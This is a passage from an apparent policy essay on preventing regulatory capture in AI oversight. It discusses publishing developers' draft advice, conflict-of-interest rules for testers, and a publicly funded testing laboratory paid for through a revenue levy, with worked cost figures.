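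A regulator that takes technical advice from developers could publish every draft rule, test and threshold they send it. A rival or a journalist could then compare those documents with the final standard and see which company's wording the regulator adopted. The regulator would have to keep trade secrets and dangerous details confidential, but those exceptions would not cover a proposed revenue threshold.

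Conflict-of-interest rules could require those who write or run the tests to disclose payments and shareholdings, and to wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired a former Army secretary two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. There may be nothing improper in that, but an official who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company. Very long waiting periods, however, would discourage the engineers regulators most need from working for them.

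Publicly funded testing could reduce both dependence on developers' tests and the burden on small firms. In the first version of the example, three sets of tests cost $30 million altogether. If a public laboratory ran them and the government recovered the cost through a levy of about 0.14% of each firm's revenue, the leader would pay $28.5 million, the challenger $1.4 million and the start-up about $71,000. No firm would choose or pay its own assessor.

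The laboratory would still need the developers' cooperation to examine unreleased models, and its director could delay one company and favour another. Favouritism would be easier to detect if the laboratory published its methods and the reasons for its decisions, except where they would help an attacker. Letting a developer ask a second, independent laboratory to repeat a disputed test would also help.
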